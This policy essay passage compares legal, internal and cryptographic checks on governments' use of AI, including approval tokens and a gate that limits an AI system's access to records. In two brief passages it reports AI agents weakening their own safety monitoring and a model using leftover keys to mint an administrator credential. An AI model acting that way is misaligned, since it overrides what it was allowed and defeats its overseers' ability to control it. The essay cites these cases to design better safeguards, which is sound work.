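Changing the law took almost five more years. In December 1986 the Justice Department argued that the requirement of "timely" notice left the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to give it. The Senate voted 71 to 19 in 1988 for a 48-hour deadline, but the House never voted on it. President George H.W. Bush then promised to give notice "within a few days", while claiming a constitutional right to wait longer. He refused to sign a 1990 bill, mainly because it would have treated some requests to foreign governments as covert actions.

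The 1991 law dropped that provision and kept the word "timely". It was the first statute to define covert action, require written findings and ban retroactive findings. It also extended the finding requirement from the CIA to every agency (Cumming, 2008, *Covert Action*).

Conner concludes that the notification system works rather well, and the congressional investigation of Iran-Contra blamed the people who broke the law rather than the law. But legislators cannot object to an action they have not heard about, and a president who expects them to object has the most reason not to tell them. The 1991 law made it harder for a president to justify not notifying Congress, but it gave Congress no way to detect when that happens.

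### Military and cyber operations

The covert action law exempts traditional law enforcement, "traditional military activities", and activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. The legislators who negotiated the 1991 law understood the military exemption to cover operations under a US commander, connected with current or expected fighting in which the overall American role is public. Hiding weapons for such an operation would be routine support and also exempt. Secretly recruiting foreigners to help with it would usually require a finding.

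This boundary is hard to enforce. Cumming describes concern that, after the September 11 attacks, the Pentagon was interpreting the exemption broadly to avoid the intelligence committees. Defence officials replied that they were only gathering information secretly. Congress has also complained that the military overuses the label "operational preparation of the environment", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023).

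The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. The rule covers operations against terrorist groups, and against countries that the United States is not openly fighting, if they carry at least a medium risk of a consequence such as collateral damage or political retaliation. It does not apply to covert actions, which need a finding.

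Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that the 48-hour notification rule would not change oversight of some operations in which the military prepares in cyberspace for a later conventional attack. The rule would be even less useful for controlling a fast AI system, because legislators would learn what the system had done only after it finished. If an AI agent stayed inside a foreign network for months, it would also be unclear when the operation ended and the 48 hours began.

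### Deeks's AI determinations

Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposes that the president sign an "AI Determination" before an agency uses a high-risk national security AI tool. The determination would:

- describe the tool and name the agencies that may use it
- conclude that it is necessary for national security and legal
- conclude that its benefits outweigh its risks

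The president would notify certain congressional committees soon after signing, then keep them informed about failures and significant changes. Deeks also suggests banning uses that are likely to influence American politics, even unintentionally. The ban would cover a deepfake made to deceive a foreign army if it was also likely to mislead American voters.

Deeks expects much of the benefit to come from inside the executive branch. Administrations have set up groups of lawyers from several agencies to review drafts of covert action findings, and they would probably do the same for AI determinations. If the president could not sign them all, cabinet members could sign for their own departments. A review in Lawfare reports that her later book adds a notice requirement modelled on the War Powers Resolution, which requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces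 into hostilities.

Deeks's proposal might not cover the example request, a domestic search for protest organizers. She lists tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people among the highest risks, but her suggested legal test covers only tools that could cause deaths or, if exposed, seriously damage diplomatic or military relations. The search might do neither. Adding detention and prosecution to the test would close this gap.

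### O'Keefe's approval by statute

O'Keefe would have Congress vote on each major system:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence.
2. It bans AI from those uses unless a statute allows it. The Posse Comitatus Act already works this way, barring regular troops from domestic law enforcement without express authorization.
3. An agency builds and tests a prototype, and asks the relevant committees which tests they want. Congress funds this work generously so that companies will take part despite the risk of rejection.
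4. The president sends Congress a proposal for one specific deployment. It covers the models, safeguards and test results, who may use the system and for what, how Congress can monitor it, and which changes staff may make.
5. Congress negotiates amendments and passes an ordinary bill. Once the bill becomes law, the agency can use that system, but the ban still applies to all others.

Congress would approve two classes in advance: testing and development, and systems unlikely to threaten liberty, such as narrow AI. O'Keefe recognizes that agencies could abuse the testing exemption. For instance, the interior ministry might "test" its system on the real records of this month's protesters. The law could prevent this by allowing tests only on invented records or closed cases.

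Officials who deliberately broke the ban and suppliers who deliberately helped them would face civil and criminal penalties. An approval could allow security fixes but forbid riskier new uses, start with a small deployment, expire on a set date, or become void if the agency broke a condition.

An expiry date makes it easier for Congress to end an approval. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one house of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision, so Congress has to pass a law to do it. Congress could approve a system by a simple majority with the president's support, but would need two-thirds of both houses to withdraw the approval if the president vetoed the withdrawal. If the approval expired after two years, the president would need majorities in both houses to renew it.

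### Is Congress up to it?

The most obvious objection to O'Keefe's rule is that gridlock in Congress would block an action that could go ahead under a notification rule. In the Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually hold up a bill, so a system that finds kidnapped children could wait years because of an unrelated dispute. O'Keefe accepts the concern but replies that automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous.

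This reply explains why oversight is needed, but not why Congress would provide it. A guaranteed vote within 90 days would help, and Congress has set similar deadlines for trade agreements. Without a guaranteed vote, frustrated legislators might slip a blanket approval into a must-pass bill, as some now want to do with Section 702.

Leaks are a smaller problem. Congress already puts secret intelligence spending in classified annexes to public bills, and could do the same with an AI system's sensitive details. When the Hughes-Ryan Amendment widened access to secrets, critics feared that too many people would learn them, but a Senate committee lawyer told Conner that few members or staff learned them.

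Congress's lack of expertise is easier to fix than its gridlock. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, with security clearances and secure computers, where experts would examine each system and members could try prototypes. It would replace some of what Congress lost when it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment. The office would still rely heavily on tests by outsiders and the agencies, so its staff would need to be able to check those tests.

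Partisan capture is the most serious objection. A president whose party controlled both houses might win approval for a system the party planned to use against its opponents. O'Keefe would give each party its own staff in the research office, with more money for the majority and protections for the minority. The minority could then expose a bad proposal but might not be able to defeat it. In Britain, where the government usually controls the House of Commons, parliamentary consent would often mean the government was approving its own request. A judge chosen without ministers' involvement is a better safeguard against that.

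Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, while President Trump remains in office. Notifying Congress is more useful when different parties control the two branches, because committee chairs have a reason to ask hard questions. But a new law requiring Congress's consent would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and a president has little reason to sign a ban on his own agencies' use of AI. A version of Deeks's proposal might be easier to pass. According to Carnegie Mellon University, she argued in March 2026 that people agree more readily on procedures than on substance.

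The pending Government Surveillance Reform Act would create a narrow duty to notify. Officials who read an American's messages without a warrant because someone's life was in danger would have to justify this to the FISC and congressional committees within 14 days, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). The duty would apply whether or not they used AI. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

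### What each rule would have stopped

Suppose the interior ministry's country had copied these American rules and proposals before the protests.

| Rule | Would it cover the ministry's search? | When would legislators hear? | If they did nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covert action law | No, because it covers influence abroad, not police searches at home | They might not | The search would run |
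| 48-hour cyber rule | No, because it covers military operations against foreign targets | They might not | The search would run |
| Deeks's proposal, with detention added | Yes | Soon after the country's leader signed | The search would run |
| O'Keefe's proposal | Yes, as a criminal investigation | Before the ministry could use the system | The search would stay illegal |

Deeks's rule might have stopped a leader who wanted to map the opposition, because opposition members on the committee would have found out. An honest but careless leader would have signed. The system could then have finished within an hour, before the committee met. Legislators could have cut off funding for a second search, but the police would already have had the names.

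Under O'Keefe's rule, the ministry would have needed a statute approving the system before it could merge the tax, travel and location records for this search. Legislators could have removed the tax records or banned searches of people at political events. The narrower search, for phones near two burning cars, might have counted as narrow AI and gone ahead without a vote. That would be tolerable if a judge still had to approve the search.

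A statute passed before the protests, like a judge's approval of a whole system, could have covered this search unintentionally. To prevent that, legislators would have had to limit searches involving political events or require a judge's approval for each tasking.

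## Approval inside the executive branch

A government that doesn't want judges or legislators to approve its AI taskings could require a second executive branch official to agree, such as the ministry's own technical chief or the head of a different department.

Whether this counts as a second lock depends on who wants to act. If a mid-level official proposes the search for protest organizers, the technical chief is outside that official's chain of command and can refuse freely. If the minister wants the search, the technical chief would have to refuse their own boss. The head of another department could refuse the minister, but would find it much harder to refuse the president or prime minister.

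### The American framework of October 2024

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25. The accompanying White House *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) covered AI in national security systems, roughly those used for intelligence, military operations or classified work. Other federal AI came under separate rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office.

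The framework banned some uses outright. Among other things, agencies could not use AI to:

- profile or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights, such as free speech and assembly
- infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- remove humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

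Other uses counted as "high-impact", meaning that the AI system's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security, rights or safety. The framework presumed this when a system strongly influenced whether officials classified someone as a national security threat, if the label could cost that person their liberty or job. Before using such a system, an agency had to:

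1. Assess its purpose, benefits and risks, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives.
2. Check the quality and origin of the data, as far as practicable.
3. Test the system in a realistic setting.
4. Where practicable, have someone not directly involved in developing the system evaluate it.
5. Look for harmful bias, train the operators and guard against excessive trust in the system.

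If the tests went badly, or the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. Monitoring had to continue after the system went into use.

Each agency also needed a chief AI officer to oversee compliance, and a governance board that included its privacy and legal officials. But the framework required the chief AI officer to remove barriers to the use of AI as well, and an officer whose success depends on how many systems the agency adopts has a reason not to stop one.

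The framework told agencies to maintain "appropriate processes" for approval by senior leaders and mostly let the agencies design those processes. It did not name an official who had to sign off on each high-impact use.

### Who could waive the rules

The chief AI officer could waive any of the required practices for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to consult privacy officials or other relevant staff and explain in writing why following the practice would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, or increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety. The officer could not delegate this decision or use a waiver to permit any of the banned uses.

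The officer had to tell the agency's leaders about each waiver immediately, and the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. Privacy officials had to include every waiver in their annual reports under a 2007 law. The framework also required a public yearly count of waivers granted and still active.

Some waivers are sensible. For example, testing a system on real medical records might expose more private information than skipping the test would. "Unacceptable impediment" is a much looser ground for a waiver, because an official in a hurry can almost always say that a safeguard is in the way.

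### The example request under the framework

Suppose the interior ministry's country had copied the framework, and the ministry treated its computers as a national security system. (If it called them ordinary police computers, the framework would not apply, though a civilian equivalent might.)

The ban would probably not stop the search, because it only covers tracking people "solely" for exercising their rights. The ministry would reply that it was looking for people who organized violence, and that going to protests was only one of the signals.

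But the search would clearly be high-impact. The ministry would have to explain why merging everyone's tax, travel and location records was better than looking for phones near the burning cars. Realistic tests should also show that the system would flag thousands of innocent people. An honest assessment would probably end the plan or reduce it to the narrower search.

| Stage | Who could object | How the ministry could still go ahead |
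| --- | --- | --- |
| Check against the banned uses | The ministry's lawyers or chief AI officer | Argue that the search is not based "solely" on protest |
| Risk assessment | The staff who write it | Get a waiver, or have more willing staff rewrite it |
| Testing and outside evaluation | The testers, or a reviewer from another team | Get a waiver, or say that an independent review is not practicable |
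| Approval by senior leaders | The minister or a deputy | No need, if the minister wants the search |

A chief AI officer who refused to grant a waiver would be an obstacle, because nobody else in the ministry could grant one. But the framework did not protect the officer from dismissal. The minister could appoint a replacement who agreed that, with another march due on Saturday, testing was an unacceptable impediment. The new officer would have to report the waiver within three days, but only to people who worked for the president, who might also want the search.

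### What remains of the framework

The 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, is no longer in force, and its framework probably is not either. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The replacement does not name the framework, but the phrase very likely covers it, because officials wrote the framework to carry out a section of NSM-25. Agencies had 180 days from October 2024 to start following the required practices, so these were mandatory for only about 13 months.

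The new memorandum bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying these limits. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* objects that the memorandum has nothing comparable to the framework's concrete rules. The general limits would add little for a search like the ministry's, since existing law might allow the ministry to merge the records and the minister could authorize the work.

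In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a "more cautious, custodial stance" than the administration took at first, rather than a loosening. The memorandum does require rigorous testing. It also gave officials until 3 September to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems, consistent where appropriate with OMB's rules for civilian agencies. Those rules, in the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), keep chief AI officers and risk practices for high-impact AI.

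A policy that followed this model closely would restore much of the 2024 procedure. Agencies' own rules may also preserve parts of that procedure until the agencies revise them. But the memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so the public may not see all the rules. A later president could also rescind the new policy as easily as Trump rescinded the old one.

### "Any lawful use"

Early in 2026 the Defense Department adopted a policy that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The policy governs what a vendor may forbid, not what the department lets its own staff do. Until June, the framework could still ban a lawful use or require tests first, even though a vendor could not object to it. Without the framework, officials have much more discretion under the "lawful use" standard,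 unless the replacement policy narrows it again.

The June memorandum applies a similar principle across the national security agencies, which must ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, block, disable or materially change an AI system they depend on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, connects these terms to the department's dispute with Anthropic.

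Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year that let an agency keep a vendor it would otherwise have to drop. They must report these exceptions to two White House advisers within 30 days. The 2024 waivers, by contrast, excused agencies from safeguards.

Once suppliers cannot refuse, the department's own reviewers have to catch more of the bad uses themselves.

### The senior review of autonomous weapons

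The Defense Department has an older and stricter form of internal approval for weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires approval from three senior officials before formal development of such a weapon, and again from three before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times, joined by the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. If the military substantially changes an approved weapon's algorithms, mission or targets, it may need both approvals again.

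The directive does not ban any type of weapon, although Lawfare reports that many people inside and outside the department think it does. It exempts several kinds from senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against incoming missiles, and it does not apply to cyber weapons. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

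Little is known about how the review works in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. Designers may also have kept a human in the final step to avoid the review, which would mean it influenced weapons it never formally examined. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), an official declined in January 2023 to tell campaigners whether any system had gone through the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department was still avoiding the question that October.

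Trump's memorandum ordered the department to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and review it every year. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried that a rushed update would weaken testing. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries could trick poorly tested weapons into killing civilians or allied troops, so that host countries would restrict American bases. He asked for answers to six questions within two weeks, but the department did not need his consent to change the directive.

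According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Senate bill would write parts of the directive into law. This would make those parts harder to change. The department told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text is weaker than that, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the senior review exists because some weapons could attack without an operator choosing the target.

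The directive's focus on the final step is a poor model for AI taskings. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system even if something else delivers the force. The same issue arises in the ministry's search, where police officers would make every arrest. A rule that applied only when a machine acted alone would not cover the system that chose whom to arrest.

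### Mistakes, and abuse ordered from the top

Internal approvers know more than judges do because they can talk to the engineers and read the files. They can also stop a project months before anyone drafts an application, and they can handle far more cases. Nine judges could not examine every AI system a government uses, but each agency's staff could review its own systems.

Internal reviewers have also found problems that judges missed. Justice Department reviewers discovered the FBI filter that let agents study an American's messages without leaving a record, and an inspector general exposed the errors in the Carter Page applications. Inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate but report to both Congress and the agency's head. Supporters of internal approval can therefore argue that careful review, followed by inspection and disclosure, would catch most bad AI assignments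 without a court.

This argument is strong for honest mistakes. A minister who wants to catch arsonists does not want a list full of volunteer medics, and will usually be glad that someone tested the system. Internal approval also works reasonably well against a junior official who wants to look up a former partner, because the approver's boss has no reason to protect that official. FBI supervisors' approval of searches about Americans is partly this kind of safeguard.

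Approval inside the executive branch works badly when the order comes from the top. When the CIA's deputy director objected during the Iran-Contra affair, the only result was that President Reagan signed a retroactive finding. Superiors can overrule or replace an approver who refuses, and a president can also fire an inspector general. O'Keefe calls it unwise to rely on the executive branch to govern its own AI in good faith.

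A refusal could still help by creating a written record and forcing the leader to find someone else to sign, but only if outsiders learn of it. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a House subcommittee that secrecy can hide an AI system's data, reasoning and mistakes from independent auditors and people suing the government, and he wants Congress to have more access. The congressional research office that O'Keefe proposes would also help, because Congress would not have to depend for information on executive bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

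AI could also weaken internal disclosure directly. Under the 2024 framework, agencies were to ensure that staff could report misuse to oversight officials. But if an AI system ran the ministry's search on behalf of three officials chosen by the minister, there might be nobody left who knew about the search and objected to it.

Internal approval should come before the judge's review, and replace it only for taskings that do not need a second lock. A statute should create the approver's post, so that the executive could not abolish it by memorandum. When the ministry applies to the judge, it should have to disclose every internal objection, waiver and change of approver. A judge who reads that the first chief AI officer refused to sign because the trial flagged six journalists will know to ask about them. For taskings that no judge sees, the approver should send each waiver within three days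 to a legislative committee that includes opposition members.

Reviewers who know that a judge or a rival party may read their objections might write more cautiously, or raise their doubts only in conversation. The approver should have to record the main reason for doubt about every tasking, including those they approve, so that recording a doubt does not seem disloyal.

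## Making AI systems refuse to run without a signed approval

Most of the safeguards described so far are legal locks. Officials can break them, and a court or inspector may punish those officials later if anyone finds out. For example, FBI agents could open some Section 702 search results without the required court order. A technical lock would have kept the results closed until an agent supplied the order.

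In the example request, a technical lock would block the AI system from accessing the tax, travel and location records until the ministry supplied an approval with the judge's digital signature. Such a lock matters most when AI has replaced the staff who might have refused to run an illegal search or reported it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests requiring authorization from several parties to make it harder for leaders to use AI systems against domestic opposition.

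### What nuclear locks do and do not prevent

Governments already put technical locks on their own nuclear weapons. A permissive action link keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. According to War on the Rocks, a military affairs publication, it is meant to stop anyone who obtains the weapon from detonating it without permission. The United States also has a two-person rule, which requires at least two screened people who understand the task to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to notice if something is wrong.

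According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, one of the signals that readies a weapon represents human intent. The weapon cannot store this signal, so a person has to enter it. Likewise, an AI system should never hold the keys used to approve its own work.

None of this restrains the president. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) calls the president "the sole authority" for using nuclear weapons. The locks protect the president's control against thieves, accidents and disobedient officers. Both people in the two-person rule belong to the same chain of command, so neither provides a second lock on an order from the president. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) argued that only major changes to the launch procedure would constrain a president who wanted to strike first without apparent cause.

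The technology does not require this arrangement. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) finds that the president's sole authority rests largely on policy tradition. War on the Rocks distinguishes the legal authority to give an order from the physical ability to carry it out. Governments could separate the two for AI taskings by giving the minister the authority to propose a search but not the ability to start it without the judge's approval.

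### A signed approval, step by step

A digital signature depends on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The judge keeps the private key secret, usually inside a small device, and uses it to sign a text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this exact text was signed with the private key. The check fails if someone changes even one character after signing.

Suppose the judge approves the narrower search for phones near the burning cars. The lock could work like this:

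1. The ministry fills in a form that a computer can read, alongside its written application.
2. The judge amends the form and signs it. The signed file is called a token.
3. The ministry gives the token to a gate, a separate program that stands between the AI system and the records. The gate checks the signature and the expiry date.
4. Each time the AI system asks for records, the gate compares the request with the token. It allows only what the token lists.
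5. The gate logs each request on a computer that the ministry does not control. If it cannot write to the log, it releases nothing.
6. To revoke the approval, the judge adds the token's number to a list of cancelled tokens, which the gate reads before every step.

The token for this search might contain:

- **Purpose:** identify the people who set fire to cars at the listed protests
- **Data:** location records from within 100 metres of the fires, and two weeks of travel records for at most 5,000 phone owners
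- **Tools:** search, match and rank, but send nothing to other systems
- **Limits:** pause before attaching names if the search flags more than 250 people
- **Expiry:** three months

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a similar design for AI agents that hand work to one another. An agent can pass on its own permissions or narrower ones, but never broader ones. The design also includes single-use approvals, each tied to a digital fingerprint of one exact action and its target. If a judge allowed the ministry to look up one journalist's phone, officials could not reuse that approval for another journalist.

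Requiring a new signature at every step would be slow, mainly because people take time to answer. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which deals with robots, would let a supervisor approve a class of low-risk actions in advance for one mission, but warns that broad reusable approvals weaken the safeguard. The same applies to government AI, where a token for "investigating serious crime" would pass every technical check but protect almost nobody.

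The ministry could disconnect the gate from the list of cancelled tokens. Short-lived tokens solve this problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that an authority can in effect revoke a time-limited licence by declining to renew it. If the court's computer renewed each token daily, a revoked approval would end within 24 hours even if the gate never received the cancellation.

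### Who has to sign?

A threshold signature requires a minimum number of people to take part. In a 2-of-3 scheme, the minister, the judge and an officer of the legislature would each hold a share of one key, and any two of them could sign.

A straight line shows how this can work. Suppose the secret key is 7, and a line crosses the vertical axis at that height and rises by 4 with each step to the right. The minister gets the line's height after one step (11), the judge its height after two (15) and the officer its height after three (19). Any two of them can combine their points to work out the line and find the 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use very large numbers, and the holders can produce a signature together without ever assembling the key.

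Three people can form seven groups, counting each person alone as a group. The table compares the 2-of-3 scheme with three alternatives.

| Rule | Groups that can approve | Groups that can block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any two of the three | 4: any pair, or all three | 4: any pair, or all three |
| Minister and judge (the double lock) | 2: that pair, with or without the officer | 6: any group that includes the minister or the judge |
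| Judge and at least one other | 3: the judge with either or both of the others | 5: any group that includes the judge, or the minister and officer together |
| All three | 1: all three | 7: every group |

The 2-of-3 scheme is weaker than the double lock because the minister and the officer can outvote the judge. If the governing party chose the officer, the minister would in effect hold two shares. The judge and the officer could also start a search that no minister had requested, which would leave nobody to answer for it in Parliament. In the United States, giving a legislative officer a share would probably conflict with *INS v. Chadha*, the ruling that stops one house of Congress from overturning executive decisions.

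The minister and the judge should therefore each have to sign with their own key. Separate signatures also show who approved what, whereas an ordinary threshold signature usually does not show which two people produced it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes approvals that need signatures from several people and count each person only once.

Threshold signatures are more useful for protecting the court's own key. Three court technicians could each hold a share of the key, and any two could sign together. A thief would then need more than one share, and the court could keep working if a share were lost. But *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026), a paper about payments, warns that people who hold key shares may have no legal authority to approve anything. The gate should therefore require the judge's personal signature as well as the court's, so that two technicians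 cannot approve a search that no judge has seen.

### What exists and what is only proposed

The ministry's own engineers might replace the gate with a program that accepts anything. Hardware attestation can detect this. When a computer starts, its chips measure the software it loads and sign a report that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how another party can check such reports before trusting the machine. The court could keep the merged records encrypted and release the decryption key only to a machine whose report shows it is running the approved gate and AI model.

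Most of the parts needed for this already exist. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tests chips that encrypt data even while a model is using it, including in systems that link several chips. The owner's operating system never has the keys to the encrypted memory. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists several smaller companies, including Tinfoil and NEAR AI Cloud, that already sell protected AI services of this kind. The survey reports a slowdown of under 7% for a small language model and almost none for a larger one.

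*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined four of the biggest suppliers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found that none offered attested AI through its ordinary service. All four can restrict who uses a model, limit how much they use it and suspend their access. Anthropic and Google also sign some records of a model's reasoning, and Google signs some of a model's requests to use tools. These signatures let each company detect tampering, but an outsider such as a court cannot verify them independently.

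Approval by several parties is much less developed. An earlier study, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), found no prototype of a system that would require several parties' signatures before a large AI training run, although researchers had compared the idea to the nuclear two-person rule. Nobody had settled who should choose the signatories, how to manage their keys, or what should happen if one did not respond. *HDP* (2026) is a protocol for recording what a person authorized an AI agent to do. It does not enforce the authorization, and it leaves simultaneous approval by several people for a later version.

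Other proposals would put the lock in the AI chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how a chip could store a regulator's public key in memory that nobody can alter, and slow down or stop if it has no valid licence. It calls research on such licensing "nascent". *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small locks across each chip, but leaves licences for particular tasks and approval by several parties to future work. New chips also take years to design and longer to replace old ones. A legislature that wants a lock soon should require the software gate and the encrypted records, and treat special chips as a possible later improvement.

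### Words the gate cannot interpret

The gate can check facts such as which records the system requested, how many people they cover and where the results are going, but not how the AI model interprets "people who set fire to cars". The model might stay within every numerical limit and still include a medic who treated burns at two of the fires.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which AI agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The gate and its log should therefore run where the AI system cannot change them, and the token should use numbers and lists wherever possible.

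*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) goes further and proposes requiring an agent to attach a mathematical proof that its next action obeys a set of rules. That could work for a rule such as "no more than 5,000 phone owners". But nobody knows how to write "do not single out the opposition" as a formula, so the judge and the inspectors would still have to look at the results.

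### When the government owns the computers

A minister who could not get a token might tell the police to copy the records and run a freely downloadable model on their own machines. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rated how well 20 ways of controlling deployed AI would work against a state that runs its own systems. Seventeen were inadequate and three gave partial protection. Two of those three, hardware attestation and signed tool calls, rely on cryptographic signatures that even a state cannot easily forge, though it might obtain the manufacturer's or supplier's keys.

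Locking the records works better than locking one model, because every model needs the records. But the tax authority uses its own copy every day, and a minister could order staff to export it. That would defeat the technical lock, but the minister would have to involve more people, any of whom might refuse or tell others. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) makes a similarly limited claim for nuclear weapons, describing measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorized use.

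A realistic aim is a lock that nobody can break without leaving evidence. Ansari recommends this standard for AI hardware, by analogy with nuclear inspections. Inspectors could compare the tax authority's export logs with the court's list of tokens, and any large export without a token would need an explanation. The legal lock is still necessary, because this evidence matters only if bypassing the technical one is a crime and someone is willing to prosecute.

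### Lost, stolen and outdated keys

People lose keys, including the most important ones. Knight-Boyle recounts that President Clinton reportedly misplaced his nuclear codes for months. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, the hospital threw away the clothes that held his code card, and the FBI later found the card in the trash.

People can also die if a lock fails and blocks an authorized action. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) requires protection against "denial of authorized use" as well as unauthorized use. For AI taskings, several judges should have keys, and the gate and its log need backups in case one computer fails. In an emergency, the gate could alert the duty judge at once and accept a token from the minister alone during the 12 hours the judge has to rule.

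AI systems, as well as people, can steal signing keys. In a 2026 test, an OpenAI model found leftover signing-key material and used it to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Signing keys should stay on separate devices that no AI system can reach.

Keys also weaken with age. RSA, a common signature method, is safe only while nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. Researchers publicly factored an 829-bit number in 2020 and an 896-bit one in September 2026.

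By the standard estimate for this kind of attack, a 1024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much. A 2048-bit key should therefore be safe for a three-month token unless someone finds a better method or builds a large quantum computer. The court's logs need protection for much longer, because someone who broke its old key in 2045 could forge an approval dated 2027 and use it to excuse an illegal search. To prevent this, the court should sign its old logs again with newer keys every few years.

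Keys built into hardware are hard to replace. Ansari notes that when cryptography fixed in a chip becomes outdated, the owner has to replace the chip. A software gate can accept a new public key, but an official who can install a new key could install their own and approve anything. Changing the court's public key should therefore require both the judge's and the minister's signatures, and the court should regularly check which key the gate is using.
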